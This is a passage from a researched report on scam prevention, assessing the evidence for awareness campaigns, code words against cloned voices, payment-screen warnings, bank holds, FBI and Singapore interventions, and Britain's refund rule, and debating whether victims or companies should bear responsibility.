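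With only 247 cases, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. But the message contained a clear instruction, and phone fraud was the most common type in the data, so this was a reasonable test of a sensible warning. Customers may not have read the message, or may have forgotten it by the time a criminal called. An anti-fraud specialist at the bank also pointed out that it is odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers from a bank.

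### What British and American campaigns measured

The British government launched Stop! Think Fraud in February 2024 and evaluated its first phase. BioCatch's *A good start with a missed landing* reports that 96% of people had some exposure to the campaign and 65% remembered it when prompted. In behavioural experiments, exposure reduced scam victimisation by 27% immediately and by 8% six weeks later. BioCatch doesn't explain how the experiments worked, but they presumably used simulated scams.

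If those figures are right, about 70% of the benefit had disappeared after six weeks. BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks and uses the figures to argue that campaigns need to be backed by stronger bank controls, so it has a reason to stress how quickly the effect faded. But the effect faded similarly in the trials of lessons described earlier.

The evaluation also found that people who recognised the campaign were more likely to say they stopped to think about suspicious messages. This is weak evidence that the campaign changed behaviour, because careful people may be more likely to notice advertisements about fraud. The campaign also reached 96% of the population, which left few people for comparison.

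The government wanted to cut fraud by 10%. On the day the campaign began, the Home Office's *Fraud factsheet* (2024) reported that crime data already showed a 13% fall since the government published its fraud strategy the previous May. Someone looking only at the 2023 and 2024 totals could have credited the advertisements with a fall that came before them.

Take Five to Stop Fraud, the British banking industry's long-running campaign, also asks people to pause and think. The steep fall since 2021 in scams by people posing as the police or a bank cannot simply be credited to Take Five, because *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an independent evaluation by Frontier Economics, found that new British payment rules also reduced fraud. Public evidence of what Take Five contributed is hard to find. POST, the British Parliament's research office for science and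 technology, describes the published evidence on fraud against individuals as limited.

Other organisers mainly record their own activity. Citizens Advice's *Scams Awareness Fortnight 2022 Evaluation* (2022) describes the campaign's aim as reducing the risk and impact of scams, then covers news stories, social media, contact with members of parliament and feedback from partner organisations. This evidence shows whether the campaign was active and visible, which it must be to work, but not whether anyone avoided a scam.

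In the United States, the FTC (2026) and other agencies ran the Never Ever campaign from June 15 to June 26, 2026, with partners including Google, Microsoft and the American Bankers Association. It taught people what government agencies and businesses will never ask them to do, such as move their money to keep it safe. *FTC’s Never EVER Campaign Helps Prevent Elder Financial Abuse*, from the international anti-scam alliance GASA, argues that a specific rule like this is more useful under pressure than general advice to "be careful".

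That is a good argument, particularly for cloned voices, because a person can apply the rule without judging whether the caller is real. But the FTC didn't mention any plan to test it in its announcement, and the campaign lasted only 12 days. The rule also can't protect anyone from a distress scam, because a daughter sometimes does need her mother to send money, whereas a bank never needs its customers to move their savings to safety.

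### Campaigns for code words

Starling Bank's Safe Phrases campaign deals with that kind of call. The bank launched it in September 2024 as part of Stop! Think Fraud, and had the actor James Nesbitt's voice cloned to show how convincing a clone could be. Its survey of British adults came before the launch, so it can provide a baseline but can't show the campaign's effect. To measure that effect, the bank would need to ask a similar sample later whether they had agreed on a phrase and whether the campaign had prompted them to.

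The American website Stay Safe Online promotes code words with a more forceful demonstration, in which visitors can talk to an AI voice that may cry or yell. This could convince them that emotion doesn't prove a caller is human. The site could test the demonstration cheaply by showing it to a random half of its visitors and asking everyone a month later whether they had set up a code word.

Far more of the Australians in CommBank's survey thought they should have a code word than had set one up, so persuading more people that code words are a good idea would miss the main problem. A campaign would do better to get families to choose one on the spot, for example by asking people at a workshop to ring a relative before they leave.

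People who have a code word may also forget to ask for it. Suppose a very successful campaign doubled uptake from the 20% in that survey to 40%, and half of the people with a code word remembered to ask for it during a distress call. The share of these calls in which someone asked for the word would rise only from 10% to 20%. Some people might also pay despite a wrong answer. In Starling Bank's survey, 8% said they would send whatever a relative seemed to need even if the call felt strange.

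Code words can fail in other ways. STV News' *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* notes that a criminal might learn the word. A scammer posing as a woman's son could also claim to be too upset to remember it, and she might believe him because her real son could forget it too. Even with a code word, she would need to hang up and ring her son's usual number.

### Australia's losses

A change in national scam losses isn't enough to establish whether campaigns work. In Australia, losses fell from a peak of about A$3.1 billion to about A$2.0 billion in 2024. In 2025, the National Anti-Scam Centre began a national media campaign, "Stop. Check. Protect.", announced in its *Targeting scams report 2024* (2025). Losses rose by 7.8% that year. Judging campaigns by these totals would mean crediting earlier awareness campaigns with the fall and blaming the new one for the rise.

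Neither conclusion would be sound, because too much else was changing. Phone companies were blocking scam calls, regulators were taking down fake investment websites, and banks were adding checks, such as CommBank's tool for verifying callers. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Quarterly Update* (2024) covers both its efforts to disrupt scams and its work on consumer awareness. Criminals were also changing their methods. Without the new campaign, losses might have risen by more than 7.8% in 2025.

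Campaigns can also change the statistics without changing the amount of fraud. About 30% of people don't report the most serious scams, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Key statistics* (2024), so during Scams Awareness Week that year the Centre encouraged Australians to "speak up, share and report scams". If a campaign raised the share who report from 70% to 77%, reports would rise by 10% even if fraud stayed the same. If fraud fell by 9% at the same time, the number of reports would hardly change, and a successful campaign would appear to have had no effect.

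The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much money people lose. In the first half of 2024, 92.9% of people who reported to Scamwatch, the Centre's reporting service, had lost nothing. More reports may still be useful because they help the authorities find scammers, but they do not show that there are fewer victims.

An earlier evaluation also did little to measure whether a campaign had prevented fraud. Jensen and colleagues describe this 2008 study of a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand, in which organisers distributed 282,000 flyers and appeared on radio and television. The study concluded that the campaign had raised awareness and increased reporting.

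### Resources designed with communities

A smaller Australian project started with the people who would use the advice. Researchers from the ADM+S Centre worked with Tactical Tech, the Good Things Foundation Australia and a national museum of screen culture on AI & You, a set of materials that includes interactive online tools, printable cards and guides for people who run sessions in libraries and community centres. The materials cover voice scams, trust, consent and privacy, and aim to make people more confident about AI as well as warn them.

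The researchers held workshops with digital mentors, who help others learn to use technology, and with people who lead community classes. They found that people often learn about AI better through local networks they trust than through news coverage or online courses. This finding can help in designing a programme, especially for people with little digital experience or limited English. But the evidence is about how people like to learn, and doesn't show that attending a session would help anyone handle a cloned-voice call better.

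The project's emphasis on shame is well founded. In CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026), 34% of scam victims who had never spoken to anyone about the scam said embarrassment had stopped them. The bank is using the research to promote conversations about scams, but 84% of respondents already thought such conversations were worthwhile, just as most people already agree with the advice to use code words.

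To test AI & You, researchers could offer the sessions at a random half of the libraries that want them, and six months later at the rest. Three months after the first sessions, they would ask people at all the libraries whether they had agreed on a code word, and check that a relative gave the same one. They could then make a mild staged call to those who had consented, and record who hung up and rang back. About ten libraries in each group, with 15 people at each, should be enough to detect a rise in code words from 20% to 40%, provided that people at the same library are only slightly more alike than people at different ones.

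### How to test a mass campaign

A bank could run the simplest test by sending its next warning to a random half of its customers. Spar Nord already had the fraud records it needed, and a random split would have given a clearer answer than the age limit did. The bank would have to be large, because fraud is rare. British banks record about 4.5 cases of authorised payment fraud a year for every 1,000 adults. At that rate, a bank would need roughly 330,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction over a year.

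A government can test a television campaign by starting it in different areas at different times, since it can't show the advertisements to every second household. Suppose it divided the country into 100 areas and began in ten of them each month, in random order. Every area would get the campaign within ten months, and until then researchers could compare areas that had it with areas still waiting. The order has to be random because officials would otherwise tend to start where fraud was unusually high, and unusually high figures often fall on their own.

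Areas still waiting for the campaign show what would have happened without it. If fraud cases fell from 1,000 to 880 in areas with the campaign and from 1,000 to 920 in areas without it, the campaign could be credited with about 40 of the 120 fewer cases. New bank controls or call blocking would affect both groups, so they would not distort the result unless they arrived in some areas earlier than others.

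Banks would supply the outcome, by counting the cases in which customers in each area had sent money to a criminal. Several choices would make the count more reliable:

- **Count cases as well as money.** One enormous loss can swamp an area's total.
- **Use the date of the payment.** Some victims don't realise for months that they have lost money to a scam.
- **Look separately at large losses.** Victims nearly always have a reason to report these, so a campaign that encourages reporting would affect them less.
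- **Track a fraud the campaign can't prevent.** If thefts using stolen card details also fell in the campaign areas, something other than the campaign was probably responsible.

The campaign would have to rely on local radio, posters, post and online advertisements aimed at particular areas. Some people in areas still waiting for the campaign would hear about it anyway, which would make it look less effective than it was. If the change in cases typically varied by 10% from one area to another, researchers could expect to detect a reduction of about 6% halfway through, with 50 areas in each group. That would be sensitive enough to check the British government's 10% target. The researchers should keep counting cases for several months after the advertisements stop, since the benefit may fade within weeks.

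This design would suit a campaign about bank impersonation or investment fraud better than one about cloned voices. British bank data don't show distress scams separately, so a code-word campaign could work well without visibly changing the figures. Researchers would need to keep the staggered rollout but measure how many families had a code word and how many used it in a staged call.

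## What stops someone who already believes the scammer?

It usually takes an outside interruption to stop someone who already believes a scammer. Gary Schildhorn kept his money because his real son happened to phone. Banks, phone companies and police can interrupt scams deliberately by holding a payment, sounding a warning during a call or contacting the victim. The best evidence that this reduces losses comes from Britain, where the value of scams sent through the main bank transfer system fell by about a fifth after a new rule made banks refund most victims. So far, the refunds don't seem to have made customers careless. There is much less evidence for any single kind of interruption.

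### Why awareness fails during a live scam

People usually hear advice about scams when they are calm. *Why aren't fraud warnings working?*, a commentary on the payments news site The Paypers, calls this a "cold state" and argues that everything changes once a scam is under way.

Once someone believes the scammer, they no longer have time to think. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) studied people who had encountered fake job offers and found that time pressure was the clearest sign that someone would pay. The study relied on people's own accounts, so those who paid may remember more pressure.

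Scammers often use the same story to frighten victims and keep them quiet. A caller posing as the local police chief told Judith Boivin, a former nurse in the United States, that she was under investigation for money laundering, then put her through to a supposed FBI director. According to AARP, she cashed in her life savings for what she thought was an undercover operation and lost nearly $600,000. The story frightened her, offered her a way out, and gave her a reason not to confide in a bank clerk, since undercover operations are meant to be secret.

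Scammers also prepare victims with answers to the bank's questions. Callsign, which sells fraud prevention to banks, writes that scammers coach victims on how to get past warning messages. A warning may even make the scammer more believable to a coached victim, because the scammer said it would come.

Hope can drive victims of investment scams as strongly as fear does. WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling* reported that a woman called Karen invested $2,000 on a fake platform, watched the balance multiply and eventually sent perhaps more than $3 million. Doubt doesn't always end such a scam, because to stop paying, victims have to accept that everything they sent is gone. An FBI supervisor quoted in KOAA's *Crypto balances skyrocketed but cashing out was impossible* said that victims cling to the hope that one more transaction will unlock their money.

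### Victims who speak to nobody

A friend who hasn't heard the scammer's story is well placed to doubt it, but many victims never consult a friend. In CommBank's August 2026 research, 33% of victims who never spoke to anyone hadn't thought it necessary, and 31% had believed they could handle the situation themselves. Embarrassment was only slightly more common than either reason.

The reasons probably apply at different stages of a scam. People have to suspect a scam before it can embarrass them, so embarrassment mainly explains why they stay silent later. The other two reasons fit someone who still believes the scammer, and a campaign against shame would do little for that person. CommBank's head of fraud suggests making a conversation before a transfer as routine as checking the amount. This could work because it doesn't require suspicion.

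CommBank found a similar pattern in the workplace. Of the employees who had been scammed, 72% hadn't discussed the situation with a colleague before realising it was a scam. The bank also calls talking to colleagues a key factor for the 305 employees who narrowly avoided a scam, but it doesn't report in its press release how many of them had done so, so the two groups can't be compared.

### Warnings on the payment screen

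A warning in a banking app appears at the right moment, as the customer is paying, but late in the scam. "By the time you're making the payment, the deception has already been successful," the same executive says in CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026).

The largest experiment on these warnings used a mock banking app (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023, *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*). The 8,958 British adults who finished the experiment each dealt with three payment requests: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent, and participants had an incentive to avoid it and pay the other two. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the app.

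Messages that stressed the possible loss or other people's behaviour reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18%. This effect was no longer significant when the fraud came third, which suggests that people had stopped paying attention. A version that warned mainly about risky payments and added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone reduced the share by 81%, and by 94% when the fraud came third. Targeting the warnings without adding the buttons had a much weaker effect.

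Akesson and colleagues tried the buttons for two reasons. Some people distrust the other party but can't find a way to stop, and a button gives them one. Postponing also removes the scammer's deadline.

The effect in real life is almost certainly smaller than 81%. Participants knew they were supposed to avoid fraud, and nobody was on the phone telling them to ignore the warning. One version of the targeted app never flagged a genuine payment as risky, so a warning reliably indicated fraud.

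The experiment also doesn't settle whether a warning should describe a particular scam. A generic warning might read, "Could this be a scam?" A specific one might read, "If someone has told you to lie to us about this payment, that person is a criminal." The specific warning at least addresses scammers' coaching of victims to lie. Researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin registered a trial, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, to compare generic and scam-specific tips shown just before payment, but the registration lists it as still in development.

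British rules already favour specific warnings. According to BioCatch's *Scam prevention*, a bank must tell the customer that this recipient is probably a fraudster, and a customer who pays anyway isn't automatically negligent. Timing may matter as much as wording. Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, from the body that oversees British payment networks, points out that a warning could appear while someone is still shopping. A buyer who has not yet agreed to buy the laptop has less to give up. (APP stands for authorised push payment.)

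A warning can't stop someone who doesn't read it. In a poll reported in Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only a third of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

### Name checks, delays and calls from the bank

When a customer enters a name and account number, Confirmation of Payee compares the name with the one the receiving bank holds. CommBank's NameCheck instead compares the details with other data available to the bank. A mismatch is useful against a fake invoice because the customer thinks they are paying a builder they know and learns that the account belongs to someone else.

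The name check is much weaker when the scammer has led the victim to expect the name on the account. A mother who thinks she is paying her son's attorney will type whatever name the "attorney" gives her, and the check will show a match if the account belongs to a person of that name who is moving money for criminals. Someone who transfers savings to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange will also see a match, because the account is theirs. CommBank describes how its tool works but gives no figures for how many scams it prevents.

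Delaying a payment gives the victim time to calm down or speak to someone while the bank can still stop it. Once the money has left, banks often can't retrieve it. British banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable scam claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). In the United States, the FBI asked banks to freeze the money in 3,900 cases in 2025 and secured 58% of it. In one case, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 to a fake attorney, and the full amount was still in the account when the FBI's request arrived. The American rate is higher partly because the FBI acts on cases that someone reported quickly.

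There is little direct evidence on whether delaying payments helps. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* calls for randomised trials of cooling-off periods. One British payment company told Frontier Economics that after it began holding risky payments, its losses were about half what it had forecast. It had also introduced new detection software, clearer name-check messages and customer education, so nobody can tell how much the holds contributed.

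Some victims will confirm a delayed payment as soon as the bank lets them, which is why banks also phone them. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that specialist teams often had to talk to customers directly to get them to reconsider, which staff called "breaking the spell". A person can ask follow-up questions that the scammer didn't prepare the customer for, whereas an app can only respond to what the customer taps. But this is the banks' own account, and it doesn't include how often the calls succeed.

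These checks mostly burden honest customers. Of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for bank transfers, about £116 now goes to reported scams. If a bank's software flagged 80% of that money and only 1% of genuine payments by value (invented rates, and probably generous), it would flag about £93 of scam payments and £10,000 of genuine ones, or roughly £108 of genuine payments for every £1 of scams. A bank can show a brief warning on every flagged payment, but it can't phone all the customers making them.

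### Warnings during a phone call

A phone could warn its owner during a scam call, before they open a banking app. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings with blind and sighted people, and the researchers concluded that people heed them. They measured only whether people pressed "one" when a call asked them to, which is the first step of the scam. They acknowledge that they can't say whether the warnings would stop anyone from giving away personal details later. They also wrote the warnings themselves and didn't test software that has to recognise a scam as it happens.

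*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment with a more ambitious system that uses a language model to predict what the caller will say next. Participants watched a simulated call from a supposed investigator. One group got no alerts, another got a single alert when the caller asked for bank details, and a third got continuous predictions. The idea is promising because a correct prediction shows the listener that the caller is following a script, which a general warning can't do. But the participants were watching a video in a conference room and judging whether it was a scam, whereas Joan, the invented mother, would have to notice an alert while she thought her son was crying.

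Software of this kind analyzes the caller's words, so the quality of a voice clone shouldn't matter much. A real call from a son who has been arrested would be harder to classify, because he may also ask for bail and beg his mother not to tell his father.

### Operation Level Up

The FBI began Operation Level Up in January 2024, with support from the US Secret Service. Agents use complaint data and other techniques to find people who are sending money to cryptocurrency investment scams, then email and phone them. By the end of 2025, they had notified more than 8,000 people and, by the FBI's estimate, saved them over $500 million.

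Of the 3,780 victims whom agents notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed. The share has hardly changed since the operation began. It was 76% in early 2025 and 77% in Justice Department figures to the end of June, which the law firm Orrick (2025) summarised.

The savings are less certain. The FBI puts them at $225.9 million for 2025, or about $60,000 per person, but its annual report doesn't explain the calculation. An agent in Baltimore told WMAR-2 News that the estimate covers additional money that people "had planned to send". If so, it depends on what victims said they would have done. The estimate would be too high for victims who would have run out of money or seen through the scam, and for any who kept paying after the call. It would be too low for those who would have paid further "taxes" and "fees" that they didn't yet know about.

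Some individual cases are still convincing. Agents stopped one man from cashing in $750,000 of retirement savings and a woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. They also referred 38 people to specialists for suicide intervention in 2025, a benefit that no estimate of savings includes.

The FBI could get a better estimate without refusing to warn anyone. Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so analysts could add up what people sent in the weeks before and after the call. If agents had more names than they could phone in a week, they could call in random order and use the people not yet called as the comparison group.

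The calls can fail because a stranger who claims to be from the FBI sounds like a scammer. Karen got an FBI email before she had sent all her money, but took it for a scam. She had good reason to be wary, since scammers also pose as FBI staff, as Boivin's did. Agents therefore give people a way to verify the agents' identity, according to TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*. People can also call their local FBI office on a number they look up themselves, the same precaution that works against a cloned voice.

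Operation Level Up is also small compared with the problem. The estimated savings for 2025 equal about 3% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud that year.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Some people still believe the scammer after the bank, the police and their family have all told them the truth. Since 1 July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to stop them from paying, under a law explained in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025).

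A police officer can order banks to restrict a person's accounts if the officer reasonably believes the person will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow on a scammer's behalf. The order must also be necessary to protect the person. It blocks transfers, cash machine use and credit, and by default it goes to the seven largest retail banks.

The law contains several safeguards:

- **Last resort.** The police must first exhaust other ways of convincing the person. Fintech News Singapore mentions help from relatives, social workers and counsellors.
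- **Access to money.** The person can apply to the police for funds to cover daily expenses and bills.
- **Time limit.** An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, so the maximum is about six months.
- **Appeal.** The person or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The order stays in force in the meantime.

The appeal is the weakest of these, because it goes to the head of the organisation that issued the order.

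The police have rarely used the power. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). Nine were still in force, and the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk. The other two had run for the full six months, which suggests that a person can remain at risk even after half a year without free access to their money.

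Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. A member of parliament had asked about milder restrictions, such as a spending limit, so that people wouldn't have to apply each time. The government decided not to prioritize these because banks said they would have to make major changes to their systems.

Nobody has published an estimate of the money saved, and 12 orders are far too few to affect national figures. Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), but the police credit other measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta. The orders may still have saved the people concerned a great deal of money. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), introduced in August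 2026, would make banks give the police contact details for everyone who must be told about an order.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the receiving bank split the cost equally. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who were not cautious enough, unless those customers are vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

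Critics of such rules worry that people will take less care if someone else bears the loss. But the rules also give banks a reason to take more care, so the overall result depends on which effect is larger.

Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the regulator, estimates that the value of these scams was 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. UK Finance reported an increase for 2025, mainly because it counts a case when the bank closes it, which can be long after the payment, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happened. The two sources broadly agree when Frontier Economics uses claim dates and leaves out investment scams, which victims often take more than a year to report. Because of that delay, the 21% estimate is weak evidence of how much investment scams changed.

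The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected firms for comparison. Their evidence is that fraud fell most where the rule changed incentives most. At the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, the rate fell by 52% to 94%, while the largest fall among the five that had received the least was 23%. Some of that difference would probably have appeared anyway, since unusually high rates tend to fall back. But several firms said in interviews that they had invested in prevention because they would otherwise have to pay.

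Some of the fraud has probably moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses through those transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, about half of the estimated fall.

The Payment Systems Regulator's figures show no surge in customer carelessness. In the 18 months to March 2026, it counted about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified for a refund (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Firms returned 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims and rejected 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. In the first quarter of 2026, they rejected 2% for that reason. Claims rose for the first 13 months and then levelled off. An early rise was likely however customers behaved, because the figures exclude payments made before the reimbursement rule began (Payment Systems Regulator, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*).

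The 3% rejection rate is a poor measure of customers' caution, though, because it partly reflects how firms apply the rule. Firms told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims on this ground, and others rejected none.

There are better reasons to doubt that refunds have made people careless. In January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and people can't rely on a refund they haven't heard of. Refunds also don't undo all the harm, since 85% of victims in a survey for the regulator reported long-term effects. And carelessness matters only if a person has doubts to ignore, whereas a father who thinks his daughter is in jail isn't considering whether his bank will refund the bail money.

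If refunds encourage people to take risks, they probably do so in small online purchases, where a buyer may doubt the seller but decide the bargain is worth it. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams of this kind, but Frontier Economics suggests that scammers may have been splitting one large payment into several small ones. The evidence rules out an increase in carelessness large enough to outweigh the banks' efforts, but better bank controls could have offset a smaller one. Any effect could also grow as more people learn about the refund rule.

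### How these measures compare with persuasion

The table compares the measures with warnings and lessons given in advance. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| Measure | Strength of evidence | Reach | Burden on genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and lessons in advance | Randomised trials, but few measured money and the effects often faded | Potentially everyone | Very small |
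| Payment-screen warnings with a cancel button | One large randomised experiment with a mock app | Anyone paying through an app | Seconds, if banks target them |
| Name checks | A clear mechanism, no measured effect | Bank transfers | Seconds, plus some false mismatches |
| Delays and calls from staff | Banks' accounts, and the fall in British losses | Payments that a bank flags | Minutes to days |
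| Warnings during a call | Early experiments that stop short of payment | People with suitable phones | None, but some interrupted calls |
| Operation Level Up | Savings estimated without a comparison group | About 3,800 people in 2025 | None |
| Singapore's orders | Too few cases to judge | 12 people in seven and a half months | Severe for those 12 |
| British refunds | A before-and-after comparison using real losses | Most consumers making domestic transfers | Some extra checks on risky payments |

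Persuasion has been tested in better-designed trials, and its best result is the five-point fall in repeat payments after the US Postal Inspection Service's mailings. The evaluation of the British rule had a weaker design, but Frontier Economics measured a more useful outcome, losses across nearly the whole market. The rule also doesn't depend on customers remembering anything. The extra work cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million fall in fraud, and the evaluators found no clear sign that customers were using bank transfers less.

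Almost all of these measures depend on a bank or phone detecting something suspicious, so scammers have a reason to collect the money in person. The FBI received only about 725 complaints in 2025 about couriers who collect gold and other valuables, but the victims lost $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000 each. Sharon Brightwell also handed her money to a driver at her door. Her bank could have intervened only when she withdrew the cash, and the caller had already told her not to say what it was for.

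## Who should carry the burden, and what does more suspicion cost?

Companies should carry most of the burden, because they can stop many scams without relying on a frightened person to spot them. Some checks still fall to families, since a bank can't tell whether a caller is really someone's son. People who call the public complacent are right that some of these checks take little effort, but that doesn't mean victims are to blame. Suspicion also has drawbacks, and a rule such as never answering an unknown number can easily do more harm than good.

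### The case for personal responsibility

Ministers in Singapore have argued that the public must do more. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told parliament that scammers will keep finding ways around official measures, so the "ultimate defence" is an alert and discerning public (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Effectiveness of Scam Prevention Measures and Whether Further Measures Will Be Taken*, 2025). Victims sent the money themselves in about 79% of scams in the first half of 2025, and he called these cases preventable.

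Mark Hines, who runs fraud products at the Canadian payments company Interac, makes a similar argument in the company's *What's the knowledge-action gap and how is it creating fraud risk*. He thinks people are wrong to skip strong protection because they don't expect to be victims, especially when some precautions take only a few minutes. Quick precautions can also protect people when companies can't, as when a victim like Sharon Brightwell pays in cash. People can be persuaded to act, as the US Postal Inspection Service's mailings to past victims showed.

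In Singapore in 2023, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim proposed that banks refund scam victims in full. Alvin Tan, a minister of state, replied that refunds that ignored fault could "lull users into complacency", according to The Online Citizen's *Banks should fully reimburse scam victims argues WP chairman Sylvia Lim* (2023). Lim cited a British analysis to argue that refunds would make banks work harder to prevent scams, as reported in MustShareNews' *WP MP Sylvia Lim Urges Banks To Reimburse Scam Victims*. The results of Britain's refund rule so far fit Lim's prediction better than Tan's. But that rule makes an exception for careless customers, so its results don't show what would happen if banks ignored fault.

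The two sides also explain young victims' losses differently. In *On the adjournment motion for losses from scams and malware fraud*, Lim treats losses among even tech-savvy young adults as a sign of how sophisticated criminals have become. In its speech *Committee of Supply Debate 2024 on Advancing the Fight Against Scams* (2024), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs notes that people under 50 made up 73% of victims in 2023 and blames "optimism bias". The figure shows that being comfortable with technology is not enough protection, but it can't show whether the reason is overconfidence or the scammers' skill.

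### The case against blaming victims

AARP and the FINRA Foundation's *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud* (2022) argues that people blame victims partly to feel safe, since believing that only foolish people get scammed lets them think it won't happen to them. In the project's survey of 1,000 American adults, 32% agreed that if you fall victim, "a lot of that is on you". AARP's *How Shame Could Cost You Money* adds that 53% saw victims as blameworthy, although 85% believed fraud can happen to anyone, so at least 38% held both views.

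If this explanation is right, blaming victims could make comparative optimism worse, because someone who thinks only careless people get scammed won't expect it to happen to them. The survey doesn't test this, but the possibility is a reason for campaigners to avoid calling their audience complacent.

Shanmugam's claim that these scams are preventable is also incomplete. A victim who made the transfer could have prevented the loss by deciding differently, but may have had no reason to. The bank that carried out the transfer could have prevented the loss too.

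*Scams in modern societies* (2020), a study of scams in China, concludes that "we cannot 'fix' human beings to defend against scams". It argues that banks and phone companies should improve their systems, and notes that they make money from the transfers and calls. The listening tests described earlier support this view of people's limits, although calling back on a known number doesn't require judging a voice by ear.

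People who work on fraud disagree about how much responsibility victims bear. Cross (2019), in *Who is to blame?*, interviewed 31 professionals in Britain and Canada. Some expected prudent citizens to look after themselves, while others said victims can't answer for things beyond their control and wanted third parties to do more. Their views depended largely on the type of fraud and how the victim had lost the money. That seems reasonable, because a man who ignores his bank's specific warning about an investment has had a chance to stop, while a mother who hears what sounds like her son crying may never get one.

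Families who try to stop a scam often say they were refused help. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026) analysed online discussions of scams against older relatives. Among the Reddit posts that described an outcome, 63% of those mentioning police or government agencies reported a refusal to help. The share was 65% for social media and dating platforms, and 42% for banks. Some posters said police had treated a payment the victim made willingly as a civil dispute. People probably post more often after a refusal than after a success, so these rates are likely too high for families in general.

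The law can limit how banks respond to scams. A vice-president at a large American bank told AARP and the FINRA Foundation that state privacy laws stop staff from discussing an account with relatives who aren't named on it. A daughter may therefore know about the scam while bank staff know about the payments, and neither can easily connect the two.

### Which companies should act?

Payment companies object that they pay for scams that start elsewhere. The Payments Association (2026), a British industry body, points out that many scams begin on social media, messaging apps or online marketplaces. Its members would gain if other companies shared the cost, but Gallup also found that scams start in many places: 17% began with a purchase on a website, 15% with a phone call, 12% with a social media post and 10% with a text message. Phone companies or social media platforms could therefore each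 stop only a minority of scams at the start, while most scammers still need a payment company to collect the money.

Poland's financial ombudsman has proposed that customers get their money back quickly and that professionals then settle who finally pays (Ziemiak, 2026, *Kto zapłaci za internetowe oszustwo?*). Victims would not have to prove whether the bank or the platform was at fault, though companies could still argue over which of them should have prevented the scam.

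A 2025 Australian law described in *BVI* (2026) requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with penalties of up to A$50 million per breach. Most of the duties do not begin until 31 March 2027, so there are no results yet. Makers of voice-cloning tools are not among the three industries.

Those companies could do more. According to Axios, Consumer Reports found weak safeguards at four of six companies and recommends that companies add a hidden marker to AI-generated audio and require the speaker to record a unique statement of consent.

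In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED about their safeguards, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). She asked how they confirm consent, and how many of the users they flag for breaking the rules are caught before the software produces a voice. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs said its safeguards include blocking clones of celebrities and public figures. That could make it harder to fake an endorsement by Elon Musk, but it wouldn't protect the son of Joan, the invented mother. Requiring the speaker to record a consent statement would protect him better, because a scammer with a clip from his social media can't make him read one out. Criminals could still use software without this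 check, or hire an actor.

Winters (2026), in testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, links the growth in scam losses to the arrival of commercial generative AI. The timing is weak evidence that AI caused the growth, and AI-related complaints to the FBI account for only about 4% of reported losses. There is a case for consent checks even if cloning causes only a small share of the harm, because they would be inexpensive.

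### What the public thinks

In a Gallup survey, 82% of Americans said the government does too little to prevent scams, including 37% who said "definitely" and 45% who said "probably". Most Democrats (87%) and Republicans (76%) held this view. But the question was only about government, so it can't show whether people would rather see companies act. The companies that paid for the survey have an interest in that issue.

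AP-NORC (2026) asked adults how much responsibility four groups have for preventing online scams. Sixty-five percent said banks and credit card companies have a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 58% for social media companies and other platforms, 57% for individuals and 54% for the federal government. The last three are too close to rank, given the four-point margin of error. Respondents rated each group separately and could rate all four highly, so the 57% doesn't mean that most people would leave the job to individuals.

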